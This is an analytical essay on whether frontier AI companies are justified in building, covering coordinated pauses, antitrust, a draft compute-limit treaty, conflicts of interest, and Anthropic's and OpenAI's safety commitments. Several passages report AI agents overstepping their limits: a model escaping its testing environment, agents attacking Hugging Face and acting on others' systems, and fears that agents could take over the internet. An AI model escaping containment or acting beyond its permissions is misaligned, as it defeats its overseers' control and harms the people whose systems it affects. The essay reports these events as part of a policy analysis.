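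Some decision theorists would go further and judge a choice as a policy shared by everyone who reasons the same way. If identical twins in separate rooms must each decide whether to betray the other, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so each does better by staying loyal. An AI investor might think that a funding round will fill with or without him, and that the money had better come from him than from someone who does not care about safety. If twenty investors think this and the round would have failed without them, they have together funded the company, while each believed he was only keeping out someone worse. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, has admitted that his investing is open to criticism when judged this way.

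The criticism applies only to the extent that people's choices are correlated. If an investor who fears extinction declines to fund AI, Mark Zuckerberg will not close Meta's AI laboratories in response. But the several groups of founders who feared AI reasoned alike. Starting another company may have been reasonable for any one group, but when all of them followed the same reasoning, the result was much of the frontier AI they feared.

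The inconsequence argument therefore does little to justify an AI company's work. A new developer does not simply fill a place that someone else would have taken, and people who cause a harm together can each be in the wrong even if it would have happened without any one of them. The worse-actor argument still holds, but only for a developer that can name a specific rival and show that its own presence replaces that rival's work or makes it much safer. This benefit must also outweigh the extra speed and encouragement that its presence gives other developers, and the developer must be building only because others are. A safety researcher deciding whether to stay at an existing company can meet these conditions more easily than someone founding a new one.

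## Whether the competing developers could stop together

A developer that justifies building by pointing to a reckless rival has a much weaker defence if that rival would also agree to slow down. The break-even condition assumes that the other developers keep building. If they would stop on the same terms, the careful developer has an option similar to the doctor's drug A, which is safer than either racing or leaving the race to somebody worse. By the end of 2026, the heads of several frontier companies had said publicly that they wanted to slow down.

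### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have stopped dangerous research together before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected and he dropped the plan. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Nobody is known to have defied the request.

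The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments the bacteria had to be too weak to survive outside it. A year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. It relaxed them as the danger proved smaller than people had feared.

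The field was small, and its leaders mostly knew one another and worked at universities on public money. They could list the experiments they were giving up, and they lost a few months by waiting. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should raise such concerns early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Companies already dominate AI research, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

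The other precedent, a pause in research on dangerous viruses, relied less on goodwill. In 2011 two teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily paused this work for a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, meaning those likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals one by one.

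The White House could do this because it was funding the work. A laboratory with private or foreign money could carry on, and private money funds nearly all frontier AI. But governments have other ways to stop a company. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with American export controls. That order restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, but it shows that the American government can act quickly against a leading developer.

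Both pauses also covered a short list of experiments, and the rest of biology continued. A more capable model is an AI company's main product, so the company would lose far more from a pause than a virologist did.

### From a missing brake to a pacing plan

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development if AI began to build its own successors. Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic said stopping alone would mainly change which company was in the lead. In Anthropic's view, a useful pause would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic expected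 to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so.

The signatories of the July petition asked for less than the headlines about it implied. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind, and they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. Their signatures are good evidence that senior people at four competing companies would like a way to slow down together, but do not commit any of the four to using it.

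In August, after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment, OpenAI paused some frontier training without waiting for its competitors and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It lasted two weeks for the newest models meant for release, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. Some readers of the announcement asked how outsiders could check that the new safeguards worked, or tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly, according to Liu (2026), in the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

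Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. On 12 September Amodei published his plan for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capability, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

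Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

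Musk replied "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman joined the call for a slowdown, and Hassabis had already raised the idea of a pause. These endorsements required no sacrifice, and Musk's company had spent the summer catching up with the leaders. OpenAI then sacrificed more when it paused training of its most advanced models in late September and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

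### Whether an agreement would be legal

If American developers agreed to pause, a court might find the agreement illegal. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright ("per se"). Agreements among competitors to restrict output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court could well treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output.

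He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a contract. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies have an agreement.

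Arguing that an agreement to stop was needed for safety might not protect developers in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected American engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead says a court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that would mostly hurt third parties, but a company's lawyers would still have to expect years of litigation and triple damages.

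On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Executives do not make an agreement just by saying similar things in public, so the subscribers will presumably need stronger evidence than those statements.

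Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private pact, but it doesn't prevent companies from supporting legislation. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at a given level of capability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. American law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation, even if it would reduce competition.

### What the governments had agreed

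After the American and Chinese presidents met in September, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a hotline for reporting incidents. They met again in November, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, and the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline is useful, since an escaped model could look like a deliberate attack. But neither country had agreed to train AI models more slowly.

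At the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and also from training it or using it internally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

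Lifland and his colleagues estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying the next model's pretraining by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that these measures would be more useful as practice for a slowdown than as a way to slow development.

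Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a motorist driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach a critical level, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks. Investors do not seem to have expected the promise to cost Anthropic much either, since its shares rose about 8% on the day it was made, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

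On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

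Congress could supply the missing parts, but had not done so by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would not stop them from using an unapproved model internally to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but it was only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development.

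The table separates the steps that stopped some work in 2026 from those that so far had not.

| Step | What it stopped | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June | Access to two Anthropic models, for several weeks | The US government |
| July petition | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning, mostly for two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most advanced models | OpenAI |
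| US–China talks | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic's November promises | The start of one training run, for at least six weeks, and some uses of new models for 14 days | Anthropic, though its evaluators could report a breach |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| Bills before Congress | Nothing yet | A federal regulator, if they pass |

Companies could end their voluntary pauses whenever they chose, and only a government imposed a halt that they could not. But the voluntary pauses count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it remained one of the leading developers.

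### Something to limit

An agreement has to limit something that outsiders can measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no company could go below until it had shown that it could still monitor its models.

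Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November. The measure has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as bigger computers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR, who remarked that a limit on computing power alone would miss much of the recent progress.

Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three faults with this measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it describes the model before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve problems or write code. A company could easily game it. And a company that had reached the limit would be tempted to spend more on reinforcement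 learning.

These are good reasons to limit several things at once. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. But Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that publishing such figures could make the race more dangerous, so it would be best for developers to exchange them as part of an agreement to slow down.

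### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the full text of an international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

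Inspectors could enforce the limits because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size would pose little threat.

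But 16 chips could train more capable models as methods improved. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match a model at today's upper limit in under three weeks. The draft therefore also bans research into better general methods, which its authors regret but think necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations.

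Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. That would raise the risk of war, particularly if the country has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also accept that people would forgo some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. But they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more than the agreement would.

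Their plan has become harder to carry out. They wanted a halt before anyone trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because a later agreement would have to control how people used existing models as well as what they trained. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, inspectors would now have to find out what a data centre's chips were running, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

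### The case that a pause is infeasible or undesirable

Amodei rejects a pause on both grounds, for the same reasons he gives for building AI at all. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will become an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that objection is right, much of the reason for a halt disappears, though people could still misuse the models.

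The most serious practical objection to a joint halt is that it would be hard to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes what Anthropic wants as an extremely complex process of arms control. Anthropic said in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever kept going in secret could take the lead. This is more worrying for a long halt than a short one, because a developer that cheats needs time to gain a large advantage, and training methods improve while the limits inspectors enforce stay the same.

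Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, so by these figures a purely American slowdown would use up the whole lead and still be too short, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. Amodei's third step therefore seems essential to his plan, although he says little about it in his November essay.

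The evidence that a modest slowdown is feasible is stronger than the evidence for a long halt. There are only a few American developers, most of their leaders say they want a slowdown, and the government has shown that it can stop them. A law could impose waiting periods and a limit on capability within the United States, and inspectors could learn from these measures how to verify more ambitious ones. Nobody has shown that a halt lasting decades would hold. But the objection that governments will never agree to one is weaker when it comes from people who have not pressed them to try.

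### The case that developers must now bind themselves

Critics can accept all these difficulties and still think developers have a new duty. In 2015 a founder could say rivals would never stop. By the end of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business had all publicly favoured slowing down. No single developer could end the race, but if these leaders were all sincere, they could end it together.

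A company could bind itself first without having to stop alone. It could sign a commitment that took effect only when named rivals had signed the same one, so it would lose nothing by signing early. Given the antitrust problem, a statute that applied to everyone at once would be safer. A company that truly wanted to stop with the others would welcome either, while one that liked its lead would object to every draft. Some of those objections might be valid, as Kaplan's seem to be, but he also offered to help find a better measure.

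Working towards an agreement could also do more good than another year of careful racing. In the favourable example from the break-even table, the careful developer's presence reduces the total risk from 20% to 18%. Suppose a joint slowdown would halve the remaining risk, to 9%. The developer could remove another 2 percentage points of risk by raising the chance of such a slowdown by about 22 percentage points (2 divided by 9). That is a large increase for one company to bring about, but the leading developer might manage it, and its rivals have offered to talk.

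### What "I would stop if others did" requires

A developer's promise to stop if others do can easily have no effect, because the others may have made the same promise and be waiting too, or because the developer can always say that its condition has not been met. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A developer that makes the promise should apply that standard to itself by naming the companies that would have to stop, the work it would give up, and the evidence it would accept that the others had given up theirs. Otherwise it could count every laboratory on Earth among the "others" and never have to stop.

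A developer should also make its own activity easy to verify, without waiting for rivals to do the same. It can admit inspectors, keep auditable records of its training runs, and give the inspectors the figures that an agreement would limit. The developer would give up little of its lead by doing this, and its rivals would have one fewer excuse.

The developer should ask its rivals on what terms they would stop, through the government if lawyers insist, and publish the answers as far as the law allows. A company that has asked and been refused has much better grounds for carrying on than one that has only assumed its rivals would refuse. The developer should also warn investors that their money may at some point pay for computers that sit idle during a pause.

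A company that has promised to stop if its rivals do should meanwhile take any pause that wouldn't let a less careful rival get ahead, since most of the harm in stopping alone comes from that. A company with a lead of several months can usually wait several weeks without losing it. The promise also applies to partial slowdowns. When OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September, a rival that had made this promise should at least have asked to see the evidence and, if it was good, slowed down to match.

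## Whether developers judge the risk fairly and keep their promises

A developer that offers to stop when its rivals do is asking people to trust that it will judge well when to stop, and that it will act on that judgement even if stopping would hurt its business. The other defences of building need the same trust. To apply the break-even condition, for example, someone has to estimate how much safer the careful company is than its rivals and how much its presence speeds them up, and the people who do this usually work for the company.

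### Judging a danger one profits from

A person has a conflict of interest if they must judge a matter on other people's behalf and would gain from deciding it a particular way. A judge who owns shares in a company is not allowed to hear a lawsuit against it, even if she is honest, because neither she nor anyone else can tell how much the shares would sway her.

Many people at frontier companies hold shares whose value depends on their company continuing to build. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an $81 billion offering, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pride may matter as much as money, because someone who has spent six years at a company and persuaded friends to join it would find it painful to conclude that the company should never have existed.

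In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that because the risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. He compares AI companies to fossil fuel companies and to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, because all of them could profit while other people bore most of the risk. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI catastrophe would kill the developers too. But a founder who stands to gain a fortune and a place in history might accept a risk that most people would refuse.

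Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% seems to count against this worry, because a self-interested company would hardly want its staff to tell the public that. However, the defence of building depends less on how dangerous AI is than on whether the company reduces the danger. Anthropic employees can keep working there while believing that AI may kill everyone, but they would find it much harder if they believed Anthropic made this likelier, so self-interest has more influence on their judgement of the company's effect. They also cannot correct that judgement from experience, because nobody will ever see what would have happened without the company.

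Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the same risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. They must also set out how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to get the industry regulated. The company therefore has to write down this replaceability argument whenever it uses it, which is more than most companies do. But Anthropic still decides how heavily it relied on the argument.

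### Who takes the job

Even without any conflict of interest, an AI company's staff would not be representative of qualified researchers, because people who think the company makes the world more dangerous mostly don't apply. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work at a careful AI company. Given the same evidence, 300 honestly believe that the company lowers the risk and 700 honestly believe that it raises it. The company hires 100 people, all of them from the 300. A new recruit might be reassured to find that all her colleagues agree with her, but they would be just as unanimous if only 150 of the 1,000 believed that the company lowers the risk.

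Selection continues after people are hired, because those who change their minds tend to leave, as Coxon did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some of them argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Each departure leaves the remaining staff closer to unanimous. Many of them joined because they feared AI, but they are likely to be optimistic about Anthropic.

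None of this shows that the employees are wrong. They know things about their company that outsiders don't, some of which may justify confidence. Outsiders should therefore give weight to employees' reasons, and very little to how many employees share them.

### The unilateralist's curse

The people who start AI companies are an even more unusual group. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each do something that would affect everybody. They all want what is best, but each may honestly misjudge whether the act would do good, and each will go ahead if their own estimate is favourable. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody has made a serious mistake.

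For example, say that five developers are considering a project that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. Each has an 80% chance of holding back, so the chance that at least one of them proceeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

Each developer in the example is careful and judges correctly 80% of the time, yet the dangerous project has a 67% chance of going ahead. With ten developers, the chance would be 89%.

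The result depends heavily on how the group decides. The table assumes that each developer also has a 20% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one.

| How the five developers decide | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 67% | almost 100% |
| By majority vote | 6% | 94% |
| All must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

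A majority vote is a good way to tell good projects from bad ones, although no individual's judgement has improved. Requiring everyone to agree is safer still, but it blocks most of the good projects because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, even if nobody can force them to. If everyone else with the same evidence has decided against a project, a developer should suspect that it is mistaken. It could also demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In the example, each developer would have to cut its chance of error from 20% to about 4.4% to bring the chance that at least one of them errs down to 20%.

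The model fits AI best where one developer's act is enough to endanger everyone and nobody can undo it. For instance, if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous AI system, people will copy them and the company can never get them back. Likewise, if a company were the first to let AI systems improve themselves without effective human control, and those systems escaped, nobody could undo it. The model also fits the founding of OpenAI fairly well. Most of the many people who feared AI in 2015 did not start a company to build it, but one group that thought this wise was enough to give DeepMind a serious rival.

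The model fits the race of 2026 less well. Developers in the model go ahead because they think the project is safe, whereas Amodei and Hubinger go ahead knowing that it may not be, because they expect others to build anyway. Correcting their estimates of the danger would not solve that problem. Several companies were also already building, so one company's restraint could no longer prevent the project.

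Developers' mistakes are also not independent, because the leading companies hire one another's staff, read the same research and use similar tests. If all five developers in the example always erred together, the chance that at least one would proceed would fall from 67% to 20%, but the chance that all five would proceed would rise from 0.03% to 20%. A majority vote would no longer help, and consulting people who think differently from the industry would be better protection.

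### The charge that the danger is exaggerated

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused a panic when the warnings were years old, and he complains that journalists assumed the people building the technology must know best. In his view, the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. It also presents technical progress as inevitable, so the public hears that AI is both terrifying and unstoppable. He thinks critics should challenge this whole picture instead of arguing about the probabilities.

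Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that present AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already misused Claude in fraud, in attempts to write malware, and in the theft of data from the Mexican government.

Ball is right that training a language model does not make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, and many people who have given this one do not work for AI companies. Ball mentions Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. If the warnings are advertising, they have also put the companies' business at risk. By late 2026, they had helped to persuade many Americans to favour a pause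 and members of Congress to propose laws that could stop a company from releasing its products.

Bengio says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to stop because they might distract from child labour. That is a good answer for the public, which can worry about two things at once, but a weaker one for a company, because an engineer working on preventing bioweapons attacks is not working on preventing fraud. Khlaaf's complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of how a company divides its safety budget, whether or not the catastrophic risks are real.

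Even if the sceptics are right and AI was never going to kill everyone, a developer who believed it might has still done something seriously wrong if he had no justification for the gamble as he saw it. He is like the doctor who guesses between drugs B and C and happens to pick the cure.

If the sceptics are right that AI is an ordinary product, the developer would also lose his best defence, which is that a careful company is needed at the frontier to stop a careless rival from ending the world. The company would have to answer for fraud and chatbot errors like any other business, without appealing to a greater good. A developer who never believed the warnings, and repeated them only to impress investors, would not have knowingly gambled with anyone's life, but he would have deceived the public. The sceptics' charge helps only a developer who has good reasons to reject the warnings and says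 so openly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Outsiders who cannot rely on a company's judgement might still rely on promises that bind it in advance. The best-known example was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023. Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic retained the promise in substance when it revised the policy in 2024 and 2025.

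On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no such general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the capability levels meant to trigger stricter safeguards had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from the tests that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible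 for one company to achieve alone. According to the research organisation RAND, nobody can yet protect a model's weights against the most capable governments, and doing so will probably require help from national security agencies.

The third reason explains why Anthropic might fail to meet its own standard, but Anthropic had promised only to pause if it failed, and a company can always pause. The real reason for dropping the promise is Anthropic's argument in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That may be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected to face one.

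In Anthropic's favour, it announced and explained the change, and made it before the old rule required a pause that it was unwilling to take. It had also always said that the policy was voluntary and would be revised. The change is therefore more like a shop changing its returns policy than a breach of contract, though customers who had bought something on the old terms would still have a grievance. Recruits chose Anthropic partly because of such commitments, and other companies and lawmakers treated the policy as a model, but none of them could hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises.

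The new policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. The old promise would have disadvantaged Anthropic most in that same situation.

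Anthropic has kept revising its policy. By its own account, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated in December. Some earlier changes had weakened the policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished some tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. The lapse was trivial, and rushed tests may well be worse than late ones, but extending a deadline after missing it is not encouraging.

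### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more generous promise in its Charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. By the autumn of 2026, the promise arguably applied. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, its leaders took safety seriously by the industry's standards, and Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement was beginning.

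OpenAI went on competing. It could argue that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or did not share its values, and nobody could prove it wrong, because the Charter does not specify who decides. The Charter also left the details to be worked out case by case. An agreement to help a rival might have been illegal for the same reasons as a joint pause.

Anthropic's promise was precise enough that people noticed when the company dropped it. OpenAI's was so vague that the company could ignore it without clearly breaking it, and Altman could leave it out of his 2026 principles with much less fuss. Critics should avoid rewarding vagueness. If they attack only the companies whose promises are clear enough to break, other companies will learn to make vague ones.

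OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 served one purpose of its Charter, which had warned against a race that left too little time for safety. But the company paused voluntarily rather than to keep a promise.

### What the companies did after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at both companies acted outside their limits, sometimes on other people's computer systems. OpenAI paused twice, each time within weeks of such an incident or a warning from its own researchers, and delayed the release of a model. Anthropic responded in September by promising to admit outside evaluators, and it took most of its other measures in November.

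Amodei described these measures in his November essay. Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited internal use of one model pending more tests, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building models to safety and security work. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now making the same move, as Nolan reports. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January.

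Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But Anthropic did not pause its smaller experiments, and Amodei admitted that these would make up some of the lost time. For the same reason, Lifland expected the delay to gain only a few days. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt a company commercially a great deal and still do little to slow the technology. The delay would then be good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though it would do little to show that Anthropic has made anyone safer.

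Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9%, nearly double their early rise, according to ABC News. But rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Moving the staff was probably a more serious sacrifice. Engineers who know how to train frontier models are scarce, and a company that wanted only to look cautious could have given up something less valuable.

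Critics have many complaints to weigh against this record. Karpf thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fear, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In September, Karpf predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. The February rewrite of the scaling policy fits that prediction well, though the November delay fits it less well.

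Other critics of Anthropic's governance say that Amodei led early backers to believe that the company would not release models more advanced than its rivals', which it began to do in 2024. Some employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment. The same critics complain that Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to keep its finances ready for a pause, then later removed the promise without saying so. They also object to its lobbying in 2024, when it asked California's legislators to narrow a safety bill so that the state could sue a developer only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. That request is hard to reconcile with its complaint in 2026 that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic's defenders can say that the bill was flawed and that the company later opposed attempts to block state laws.

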